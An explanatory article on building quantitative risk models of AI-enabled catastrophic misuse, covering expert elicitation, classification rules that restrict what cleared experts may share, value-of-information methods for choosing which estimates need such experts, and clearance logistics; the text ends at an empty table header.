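# Recruiting experts with classified or hazardous knowledge for AI catastrophic risk models

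## Risk models, expert estimates and restricted knowledge

An AI risk model is a chain or network of events leading from an AI system's capabilities to real-world harm, with a number attached to each event. Researchers build these models to estimate how likely someone is to use AI to cause a catastrophe with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or through a cyberattack, and how bad the result would be. Such catastrophes are rare and some have never happened, so many of the numbers have to come from experts instead of past cases.

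Some of the best-informed experts gained their knowledge in classified government programmes. Others do unclassified work but know things they consider too dangerous to spread. Neither group can freely publish what it knows, and a model built without them may miss facts that would change its results. Using their judgement in the model without revealing the restricted information raises legal and methodological problems.

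Regulators have begun to ask for AI risk models, although there is no agreed way to build them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the phrase.

### From attempts to expected harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps between a hazard and a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The paper treats an AI system's test scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output must be in units of likelihood and harm.

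Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute risk as the product of how often someone sets a chain of events going, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency in two, because AI can draw in new attackers and can also let each attacker try more often:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × harm per success

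Each p is a conditional probability, so p₂ is the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 already has. In an invented example, ten groups make two attempts a year each, and every attempt must pass three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.05, and the twenty attempts produce an average of one success a year. If each success causes $20 million of harm, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI system raises only the middle probability, from 0.25 to 0.35, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.07 and the expected harm rises to $28 million. The extra $8 million is the uplift, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using AI. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year rises from 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%, to 1 − 0.93²⁰, about 77%.

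One secret fact can matter a great deal because the model multiplies its terms. An error in any one of them makes the result wrong by the same factor. If the true value of a single node (an event or quantity the model needs estimated) is a tenth of what the panel believes, the total is ten times too high, even if every other estimate is right.

Real models are more complicated than a single chain. Where attackers have several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, with one factor for each route. Nodes are also correlated, because an AI system that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others. The number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten in a model with five parameters to forty-five in a model with ten. Most current models still assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

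### Where expert judgement enters

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, divide the work into six steps. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they expect it to apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks too.

The modellers begin by choosing scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and method types. Their cyber example has 560 combinations, which they prune using the historical record and plausibility. Cyber experts check the choice. The authors concede that this selection method favours attacks resembling past ones. In step 2, they break each scenario into nodes until an expert could estimate each one. Finer nodes are easier to think about and show where an attack is most likely to fail. They also require more resources, and if experts picture different mechanisms behind neighbouring nodes,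 the combined answer may describe no scenario that could happen.

In step 3, the modellers set the baseline, which is the risk without AI. They rely on historical rates and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews every scenario in full. In step 4, they choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, mostly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and specialists confirm that the tasks are relevant to the node in question.

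The model depends most heavily on experts in step 5. The modellers ask them what the probability at a node would be if a given task were the hardest an AI system could reliably do. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty and interpolate between the answers. In the last step, a program fits a distribution to each expert's answers, draws a value for every node and calculates the total. It repeats the draw and calculation to build up a distribution of overall risk. In each draw, all the values come from one expert, and every expert is equally likely to be selected.

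The questioning in step 5 is an elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. In the classic form, the Delphi study, experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", which adds a group discussion between the two rounds of estimates. For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the range as well as the guess is meant to curb overconfidence.

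An earlier pilot used the procedure at small scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single node, the probability that a criminal group succeeds in producing the malicious software for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the baseline without AI was 25%. For each of five benchmark tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter an estimate with a short written reason, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The estimates came to 30–35% with the AI systems of the time and 40–65% with a system able to solve the whole benchmark. Only seven people answered every question and they disagreed widely, so the figures are better read as a demonstration of the procedure than as a measurement of the risk.

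A full model takes far more work and can occupy an expert part-time for up to a month. It may have tens of nodes, each with five levels of difficulty, and the modellers keep the same panel throughout because estimating one node helps with the next.

### Why experts give reasons as well as numbers

In the pilot, some participants interpreted the question differently from the rest. Murray and colleagues learned how their interpretations differed in conversations after the workshop, and dropped two experts' answers. The percentages alone would not have shown the mistake. The discussion phase in IDEA is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people defend their answers, rather than produce consensus. In the larger method, practised forecasters join the discussion to question the specialists' reasoning.

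Written reasons also give a reviewer something to check. While testing their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities with rationales, after secretly falsifying both the number and the rationale for three of them. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one specialist was tested, and we cannot tell whether the objections were prompted by the false numbers or the false rationales.

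The same team compared human experts with a language model playing the part of experts. The model's estimates of harm differed from the humans', and the estimates alone would not have explained why. The written rationales showed that the model was much more pessimistic about how useful an AI system would be to attackers merely because it had mastered one narrow benchmark. Rationales are also useful after a study ends. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their expert workshop wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, so that someone can tell which estimates are out of date when new evidence comes in.

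All this assumes experts who are free to explain themselves.

### Who holds the restricted knowledge

Staff at weapons laboratories know which stages of a weapons programme gave competent teams trouble, including problems that were never published. Intelligence analysts may know how many groups have shown serious interest in such weapons, and may know of plots that failed without becoming public. This knowledge can help estimate the number of actors and attempts, on which public records are thin. Military cyber operators have seen how often real operations against defended networks succeed. Scientists from closed programmes can describe how long the work took and what went wrong, but their number is shrinking because some programmes closed decades ago. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969.

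AI company staff are also worth recruiting because they may have unpublished test results or records of how people have tried to misuse a system. Employment contracts, rather than secrecy laws, usually restrict what they can share.

These experts would be hard to recruit even without secrecy. Jackson and colleagues describe human specialists as the most valid source of estimates but a scarce one, and those who also understand current AI as even scarcer. Language models used in place of experts do not fill this gap, because their answers reflect their training data. An agency that wanted to give such a model classified material would have to consider separate guidance from the US government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO Notice 2026-01).

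### Three kinds of restriction

Ordinary classification, which covers most American government secrets, rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). ISOO, the National Archives office that supervises the system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still defines the rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced; it falls into one of eight listed categories; and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories cover much of the information needed for a catastrophe model: intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

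The classification level depends on the expected damage to national security. "Confidential" means damage, "Secret" means serious damage, and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. When in significant doubt, officials are supposed to choose the lower level or not classify at all. Information is normally declassified after ten years, or up to twenty-five if the official so decides, with exceptions such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, officials often classify more than these rules allow. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Lauren Harper, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls overclassification rampant. Some of what experts hold back is therefore probably harmless, but they have no authority to decide that themselves. The order encourages them to challenge classifications they think are wrong, first through their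 agency and then through an appeals panel.

Nuclear information is governed separately by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which takes precedence by the executive order's own terms. The Act's definition of this information, which it terms Restricted Data, is reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982). It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category. Ordinary classification begins with an official's decision, but new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born secret". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), it is presumed secret until the Energy Department's director of classification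 has ruled on it.

The nuclear classification rules also apply to people with no government connection. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine, personally and in writing, that information someone generated privately is Restricted Data. The extent of this power is unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled largely from public sources, but dropped the case once similar material appeared elsewhere. Two related categories also matter to risk modellers. "Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified, despite its name, and concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. "Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information" covers the nuclear programmes of other countries and subnational groups, so it could include an estimate of a terrorist organisation's progress on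 nuclear work.

Some information could enable serious harm even though no secrecy law covers it. For example, a university biologist working without government money may notice that a step everyone believes is difficult has become easy. The executive order does not apply because the government neither owns nor controls the finding, and the order in any case forbids classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security". Such a finding is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause or enable harm if it spread, whether or not it is classified. The biologist has no security office to consult, and only personal judgement, professional norms or an employer's contract may restrain them from publishing. Interviewing experts about such information therefore needs its own methods.

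The mix of restrictions differs by type of catastrophe. Nuclear risk models are limited mainly by Restricted Data, and models of state cyber operations by ordinary classification. In biology, old weapons programmes and current intelligence are classified, but most modern research is not. What is classified is also changing for AI itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Step 4 of the risk-modelling method relies on benchmark results, so some of the inputs to cyber risk models may now be classified too.

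### Clearance and the duties that follow it

To see classified information under the Obama administration's order, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know is a finding by the executive branch that the person requires the particular information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Two scientists with identical Top Secret clearances may therefore have no right to discuss their work with each other. An agency can also require its consent before anyone passes its information on. Special access programmes add further requirements for especially sensitive subjects.

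These rules severely limit an independent study's access to classified information. A risk model that a university or charity builds for itself is not a governmental function, so taking part in it does not establish a need to know. An outside researcher also cannot get a clearance first and find a use for it later, because agencies must establish the need for access before they start the clearance process. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers and some former senior officials, but the order has no such provision for people who model future risks.

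The standard American nondisclosure agreement for classified information binds signatories for life unless the government releases them in writing. Even a scientist who retired twenty years ago must therefore ask an authorised official before disclosing information if unsure whether it is classified.

Many cleared people must also submit writing on relevant subjects to their former agency for prepublication review before any outsider sees it. The scope of this duty varies with the agency and the agreement, and is generally broadest for those who have had access to intelligence sources and methods. The US Supreme Court upheld the requirement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which a former CIA officer lost the profits of his book because he had published it without review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained any secrets. Review can take longer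 than a Delphi round allows, and the executive order's procedure for challenging classifications does not apply to documents submitted for prepublication review.

Britain imposes similar restrictions through the Official Secrets Act 1989, which binds people whether or not they have signed anything. Current and former members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about their work without authorisation, and prosecutors need not prove that the disclosure did damage. Most other officials and government contractors commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging and falls in a listed field such as defence. The British classification levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and access to Top Secret normally requires a more intrusive check called Developed Vetting. Like their American counterparts, cleared British experts should expect to need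 permission before joining an open study.

### What a cleared expert may say in an open study

A security clearance does not by itself keep anyone out of an open study, because the law restricts information rather than people. Cleared experts may contribute anything based on unclassified knowledge, subject to any review their agreements require, but they may not pass on classified information, even in a new form. The Obama administration's executive order on classification applies the original classification to information reused by "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form", so rewording a secret or turning it into a percentage does not declassify it.

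Problems arise when a secret, or something close to it, is already public, because a leak does not declassify information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (1997), which the current regulations retain, bars people authorised to hold nuclear secrets from telling anyone whether a secret that has come out is still classified, or whether the published version is technically right. A Delphi study asks for this kind of confirmation when it shows participants other people's claims and invites them to say which are right.

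| What the study asks for | Where a cleared expert stands |
|---|---|
| Comments on wording, method or the treatment of probabilities | Usually free to answer |
| An estimate on a subject outside their secret work | Usually free to answer, though review may still apply |
| An estimate on the subject of their secret work, argued from published sources | Possible, normally after review, if the choice of sources does not hint at which are correct |
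| A verdict on a published claim that touches classified matter | Should decline, and should decline in the same way whether the claim is true or false |
| A number that draws on classified knowledge | Only after an official security review has released it |
| The classified reasons behind a number | Only in a secure setting, to cleared people with a need to know |

The row on published sources is awkward because an expert who knows the secret answer cannot forget it, and may drift towards public sources that agree with it. Some experts will overcorrect and steer away from the truth to avoid suspicion. Neither the modeller nor the expert can easily tell which has happened.

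### When a probability is itself a secret

A probability on its own is often harmless to share. The chance that an unspecified group completes an unspecified stage of an attack combines so many considerations that it reveals none of them. But the executive order has no exemption for numbers, and a probability can reveal restricted information if the question is narrow enough. The chance that a particular defence stops a particular kind of intrusion shows how well that defence performs, and the order's list includes system vulnerabilities and capabilities.

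An estimate can also reveal restricted knowledge if it differs sharply from what everyone else believes. Suppose the published evidence suggests that a competent group would complete some step 40% of the time, and a cleared expert who knows of an unpublished obstacle says 2%. Readers don't learn how the obstacle works, but they have good reason to think there is one at that step. Averaging hides most of this. If nine panellists say 40% and one says 2%, the mean is about 36%, which would not stand out. Publishing the ten answers separately, as is normal scientific practice, reveals the outlier even with the names removed. The 2025 pilot study lists every participant's estimates in an appendix. A sharp change in an estimate between rounds can reveal just as much.

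Good modelling conflicts with secrecy here. Murray and colleagues split nodes until an expert can estimate each one with confidence, but the more specific the question, the more a truthful answer discloses.

A collection of unclassified numbers can itself be classified. Under the compilation rule, section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's order, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual tests and that the items do not reveal separately. The nuclear regulations also allow classification by association or compilation. A finished risk model is a natural candidate because its purpose is to relate items to one another. Murray and colleagues claim that their method exposes the bottleneck in an attack, the step most likely to defeat the attacker. This shows defenders where to spend money,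 but it could also help attackers decide where to focus their effort. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured sharing general insights widely but keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies, with access depending on security clearance or legal mandate.

The rule applies only to information the government owns, controls or has had produced, so a think tank that assembles published facts at its own expense is generally outside it, except on nuclear subjects. A study done under a government contract or grant is more likely to be covered. If the contractor or grantee produces something it believes needs classifying, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide. Research that began openly can therefore end up classified. When an expert answers questions over a month, nobody can be sure in advance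 which answer will make the combined answers classifiable.

### What a careful expert does

Experts who say too much, even through negligence, may lose their access and their job, and in serious cases face prosecution, but they lose nothing by saying too little. It is therefore sensible for them to refuse invitations from strangers, and those with the most to protect have the strongest reasons to refuse. The modeller usually cannot tell whether an expert refused because of secrecy or lack of time.

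An expert may instead agree to answer from public sources only. This is honest if the study reports it. Otherwise, readers who see a weapons scientist or a former intelligence analyst on the panel list will assume that the estimate reflects that person's restricted knowledge, which was deliberately left out.

An expert may also give a number and decline to explain it. This can add real knowledge to the model, provided a security review has cleared the figure for release. But without the expert's reasons, the other panellists cannot weigh the argument or learn from it, nobody can correct a misread question, and no one else on the panel can find out whether the number reflects restricted knowledge or a mistake. Murray and colleagues' simulation weights every expert equally, so an unexplained 2% counts as much as a carefully argued 40%.

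## Deciding which estimates need restricted knowledge

Most nodes in a catastrophe model do not need an expert with a security clearance, and experts of any kind are hard to recruit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a full set of answers for one ransomware scenario would require fifty estimates per expert per round. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. Clearances add cost and delay, so a modeller should identify which nodes justify them before inviting anyone.

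### Sorting the nodes

Whether an estimate needs restricted knowledge depends mostly on who has observed the event and whether they have published counts of it. If good public counts exist, drawn from cases like those in the model, the node needs only a literature search and a reviewer. If the public record is thin but a weapons programme, an intelligence agency or a company has seen the event many times, restricted knowledge would probably change the estimate. If nobody has ever observed the event, a cleared expert has to guess like everyone else.

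| Model | Published evidence can settle it | Restricted knowledge would probably move it | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | How quickly health agencies have noticed natural outbreaks | How often competent teams failed at a stage that the literature treats as routine | How many more people would try if they no longer needed a specialist's help |
| Nuclear | How many countries run civil reactors | How many smuggling plots the authorities stopped without announcing it | Whether a group that obtained a weapon would use it |
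| Cyber | What companies spend on recovering from a reported breach | How often state operators get into well-defended networks | How defenders will respond to AI systems that do not exist yet |

Cyber models have the most public data, though it is rough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but modellers can see that gap and allow for it. Data on the attackers is much worse. Murray and colleagues found little on how many there are or how often they try, because attackers mostly publicise their successes and victims often keep quiet. The team modelled state attacks in coarser steps because the methods were so often unknown. Security companies hold some of the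 missing data, and a modeller needs the company's permission to use it, not a security clearance.

Anterola and colleagues argue that in biology the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all unobservable, because sophisticated modern attacks have effectively never happened. Experts therefore cannot use outcomes to correct a wrong estimate. Not every biological node belongs in the last column, though, because veterans of closed programmes have seen parts of the work succeed and fail. Anterola and colleagues call for panels that include biological-weapons experts, biodefence practitioners, and biosecurity specialists who can interpret AI test results.

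Most technical nodes in a nuclear model go straight into the middle column, because Restricted Data covers them.

Many nodes fall under two columns, and the modeller should split them. For example, "the chance that a group with AI help completes this stage" combines the chance without AI and the change that AI makes. A retired weapons scientist may know the first well but has never seen the second. Asking for both in one number wastes the scientist's knowledge of the first and makes a guess about the second look like expert judgement.

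Disagreement on an open panel is a poor guide to which estimates need restricted knowledge, because experts disagree both when the answer is secret and when there is no answer yet. In the ransomware study, experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers spread further apart as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Security clearances would not have resolved much of this disagreement, because the AI systems did not exist.

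### The value of learning one quantity

Even if restricted knowledge would change a node's estimate, the node may not justify a cleared panel. A usual check is to vary each input and see how much the final figure changes. In their workshop paper on AI risk models, Jackson and colleagues reason that errors in a parameter matter less if the final figure hardly responds to it. But even a large change in the final figure may not change what anyone should do.

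Intelligence agencies face this problem when they choose what to collect. In *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asked whether the United States would gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet interceptors, and proposed a way to measure the difference.

Health economists have a standard measure for such choices, the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). It is the average gain from learning one uncertain quantity before making a decision. *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, a paper on how to compute it, builds the definition from the best choice available with and without the knowledge. In slightly simpler notation:

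EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[ max_a E(NB_a | φ) ] − max_a E(NB_a)

Here φ is the quantity to be learned, a is an available option, and NB_a is its net benefit (benefits minus costs). In the first term, the decision-maker learns φ, averages over everything still uncertain, and then picks the best option. The outer E_φ averages over the possible values of φ because nobody knows its value in advance. The second term is the value of choosing now, on current beliefs.

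The expected value of information is never negative, and it is zero unless some possible answer would change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial by health modellers, explains that this condition is central to the method.

### A worked example

In an invented model, attackers make 0.5 attempts a year, or one every two years. Each attempt must pass through acquisition, with probability 0.2, then production, then delivery, with probability 0.5. The chance of production depends on a fact that only cleared experts know. Open-literature experts think there is a 0.3 probability that the fact makes production fairly easy, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.3, and a 0.7 probability that it makes production very hard, in which case the figure is 0.02. The average is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.104.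 A successful attack costs $10 billion, so

expected loss = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.104 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $52 million a year

A government can buy a safeguard for $40 million a year that removes 80% of the loss. On current beliefs, the safeguard saves $41.6 million a year, a net gain of only $1.6 million, so the government should buy it.

| $ million a year | Production 0.3 | Production 0.02 | Average |
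|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no safeguard | 150 | 10 | 52 |
| Loss the safeguard prevents | 120 | 8 | 41.6 |
| Net gain from buying it | 80 | −32 | 1.6 |
| Net gain from the better choice, knowing the fact | 80 | 0 | 24 |

A government that knew whether production was easy would buy the safeguard only if it was. Its average net gain would be 0.3 × $80 million, or $24 million a year. It can expect $1.6 million without the knowledge, so the knowledge is worth $22.4 million a year. All of this value comes from the case where production is hard, because the government then avoids spending $32 million a year on protection it does not need.

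Suppose the experts are also unsure about delivery, but know that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, with an average of 0.5. The safeguard nets about $0.8 million at 0.49 and about $2.4 million at 0.51. The government would buy it in either case, so learning the exact figure is worth nothing, even if that figure is highly secret. If delivery were equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the safeguard would be a bad buy at the lower value, and knowing which was correct would be worth $3.4 million a year, still far less than the fact about production.

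The value of the secret about production also depends on the safeguard's price. If the safeguard cost $5 million, the government should buy it whether production is easy or hard, and if it cost $130 million, the government should not buy it in either case. At both prices the secret would be worth nothing because it would not change the decision. A modeller therefore cannot rank nodes by the value of a secret without naming the decision the model is meant to inform.

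These figures are also upper limits on what a new study of the chosen parameters can gain, as Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014) explain in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, and a panel of experts is a very imperfect study. If cleared experts reported whether production was easy or hard and were right four times in five in either case, their answer would be worth $13.1 million a year instead of $22.4 million. The comparison with a panel's cost should use the lower figure and also allow for leaks and for links between nodes, which complicate the calculation.

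Cleared experts are worth recruiting where the formula gives a high value and somebody has been in a position to observe the event. The node with the highest value may be in the "nobody knows" column. In that case, the money is better spent on experiments, or on safeguards that work whatever the answer is.

### Using it on a full model

The example is easy to work by hand because the inputs are independent and the model only multiplies them. *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* notes that such "sum-product" models need no nested simulation. In the general case, the obvious method is to draw a value for φ, simulate the other inputs many times, and repeat this for each new value of φ. The paper reports that other researchers suggest about 10,000 draws at each level, which comes to 100 million runs.

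The health modellers' guide describes a method that needs less computation. It takes one ordinary set of simulation runs and, for each option, fits a flexible curve that predicts net benefit from the value of φ. The curves show which option would be best at each value. In the guide's example, reliable results for several parameters at once took more than 5,000 runs. A risk model that already ends in a simulation can reuse its existing runs. However, if each run takes all its values from a single expert, as in the method Murray and colleagues use, the curve may attribute the influence of other nodes to one node, because pessimists tend to be pessimistic throughout and the nodes' values are therefore correlated.

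Some models are used only to report a risk figure, not to make a decision. For these, the guide's version measures how much learning φ would reduce the variance of the figure, on average. In the example, learning the fact about production would remove more than 99.9% of the variance in expected loss. Learning delivery exactly would remove less than 0.01%, if all values between 0.49 and 0.51 are equally likely. This version is useful for an early ranking, but it can rank a secret highly even if learning it would only make a published number more precise.

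### Where the method fails

Every number in the calculation comes from people who do not know the secret, so they have to guess how wide the uncertainty is. The result is sensitive to that guess. If the open panel had given easy production a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected loss would have been $24 million, the government would not have bought the safeguard, and the knowledge would have been worth $8 million a year.

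We have little reason to trust experts' sense of their own uncertainty here. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates lay far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8. Experts on a panel can also all be wrong even when their estimates agree closely.

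It is worse if the panel does not know that a relevant secret exists. If its members have never heard of any hidden obstacle and all place production between 0.101 and 0.107, the safeguard pays for itself throughout that range, so the formula gives the secret a value of zero. If the true figure is 0.02, the government loses $32 million a year and the model does not show the loss. In Murray and colleagues' method, the ranges that experts supply express their uncertainty only "within the bounds of the model", and an obstacle nobody on the panel has heard of is outside those bounds. An unknown route around a step is also outside them, because the model has no node for it. In their biological model, Anterola and colleagues leave open how far attackers can substitute one route for another at some stages, so even the shape of the diagram may need restricted knowledge.

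Shortening a questionnaire can remove questions that need restricted knowledge. The ransomware team saved time by not asking about nodes whose baseline probability was 85% or more. This is reasonable if the baseline is right, because AI can raise such a probability by at most 18% in relative terms. But if a closed programme had found that the step fails nine times in ten, the rule would exclude the node that most needed a cleared expert.

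A partial remedy is to calculate how far each node would have to move to change the decision, which doesn't require guessing how likely that move is. In the example, the safeguard is no longer worthwhile if average production falls below 0.1 or delivery falls below 0.481. A drop of about 4% in any one term is enough. The zero value for delivery therefore depends entirely on the panel's claim to know delivery within 2%. Because the attack has never happened, a modeller should ask where that claim came from before believing it.

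A government sponsor can also have a cleared reviewer check the sorted list before recruitment starts. The reviewer could move nodes into the restricted column without giving reasons. But if only one node moved, everyone who saw the list would know that restricted information about it exists, so the reviewer should move some harmless nodes as well.

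## Assembling a panel of cleared experts

In the United States, a modeller who has identified the few nodes that justify cleared experts can recruit them only once a government body wants the estimates. Most of the work comes before the experts answer any questions.

### From sponsor to stored answers

The modeller begins by finding a sponsor. An organisation needs a facility clearance before its staff may see classified information. Under the contractor rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, it cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it to meet a legitimate government need. The best sponsor is an agency that will use the estimates and controls the relevant secrets. If the secrets belong to several agencies, each may have to agree.

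The sponsor then needs a legal basis for the work, usually a contract. It should name the nodes, set the highest classification the panel will handle, and commit the sponsor to submitting the results for security review by a fixed date. Modellers should insist on this deadline early, because they have little leverage once the panel has met.

To hold a facility clearance, an organisation must exist under US law and be located in the United States, which rules out SaferAI, the French non-profit behind much of the modelling work described above. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. It must also declare foreign ownership and influence, and the government may ask it to reduce its foreign income. Universities find the process a poor fit. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by the Information Security Oversight Office (2026),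 one speaker argued that the government should not force them through a process that mirrors the one for companies.

An agency can reduce this burden for a small panel in two ways. It can request a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if it shows a compelling need and accepts the risk in writing. It can also hire the experts and modellers as its own consultants and run the elicitation in its own building. The contractor rule does not cover these consultants, whom the agency vets under its own procedures.

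A contractor may request individual clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only for as many people as the work requires. The rule forbids requesting clearances to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a research group cannot clear twenty specialists in case it needs them for a future model. The sponsor must also confirm each panellist's need to know, and separate authorities decide on access to nuclear secrets, special access programmes and the most sensitive intelligence. Two members of one panel may therefore be allowed to see different evidence about the same node.

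If a contractor hosts the panel's meeting, a government agency must take charge of security and approve the location, the announcements and everyone who attends, under a rule that FindLaw reproduces. Under the Department of Commerce's staff checklist, *Classified In-House Gatherings and Impromptu Meetings* (2022), organisers switch off and unplug any equipment that could transmit outside the room, then test whether someone outside can make out normal conversation, paying particular attention to vents and ducts. The program that combines the estimates must run on a computer approved for the most highly classified input.

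The modellers write the questions with a classification specialist, because a question can disclose something even without an answer. For example, asking how often a particular detector fails under particular conditions reveals that someone suspects it might. Each question should have the lowest classification that still lets the experts understand it. The form should have separate boxes for classified and unclassified reasons, so that a reviewer can release the unclassified ones without rewriting them.

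The rounds can follow the IDEA format of private estimates, discussion and revision. Anonymity is harder to preserve than on an open panel, because few people worked on any one programme and a reason that mentions a particular failure may identify its author. A cleared facilitator can paraphrase the reasons before passing them round. The facilitator must also remove whatever some members have no need to know, or divide the panel by access, in which case some experts never hear the best argument against their view. Consultants to a contractor are not allowed to take classified work home, so a month of part-time estimation can require travel throughout the month. This is another reason to give a cleared panel only a few nodes.

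Someone has to keep the experts' reasoning after the panel finishes. The eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* makes contractors responsible for classified material in their custody and requires storage approval separate from the facility clearance. If the clearance ends, the contractor must return the material or dispose of it as instructed. A study can therefore lose the arguments behind its estimates when the contract runs out. The sponsor should agree at the start to keep these arguments, indexed by node and date, and to let a later panel read them.

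### How long clearances take

Recruiting people who already hold clearances is the quickest way to shorten the schedule. For everyone else, official figures for how long a clearance takes vary with the group and the cases counted.

| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, whole process, reported September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |
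| National security posts across government, whole process, January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Fastest 90% |
| Background investigation only, April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | All |

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported the contractor figures, which come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the agency that carries out most government background investigations. The other two rows come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which groups Top Secret with other high-risk posts and Secret with moderate-risk ones. For April–June, the council projected that the whole process would take 146 days for the Top Secret group and 82 for the Secret group, against targets of 75 and 40.

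For a panel run by a research contractor, the most relevant figure is 243 days. The investigation takes 97 of those days, and the decision that follows takes 126. The facility clearance adds further delay, though DCSA's goal is to finish vetting organisations within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases. Intelligence agencies are slower. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells job applicants to expect nine to twelve months on average, and warns that an existing clearance may not shorten the process.

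None of these numbers is very precise. *DCSA Processing Times* (Jones) reports that the Government Accountability Office sampled 42 official timeliness statistics from mid-2024 and found 36 inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Agencies say they have since corrected the calculation. DCSA is trying out AI on small decisions within background checks, and the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, implies far faster checks than the contractor averages do.

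Temporary eligibility, which normally lasts up to a year, can let someone start sooner. However, a temporary Secret clearance does not cover nuclear Restricted Data, and the holder cannot appeal if the government withdraws it. Moving a cleared person to a new organisation is much faster, taking about two days within the Defense Department, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

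An eight-month wait can also make the questions outdated, because the AI systems on the market will have changed by the time the panel meets. Questions in the form Murray and colleagues use will stay relevant longer than most, because they specify the hardest task an AI system can do rather than naming a system.

### Four kinds of panel

Many studies cannot follow this process, or do not need to. Their researchers can draw on people with experience of classified work in three simpler ways.

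| Panel | What the modeller receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
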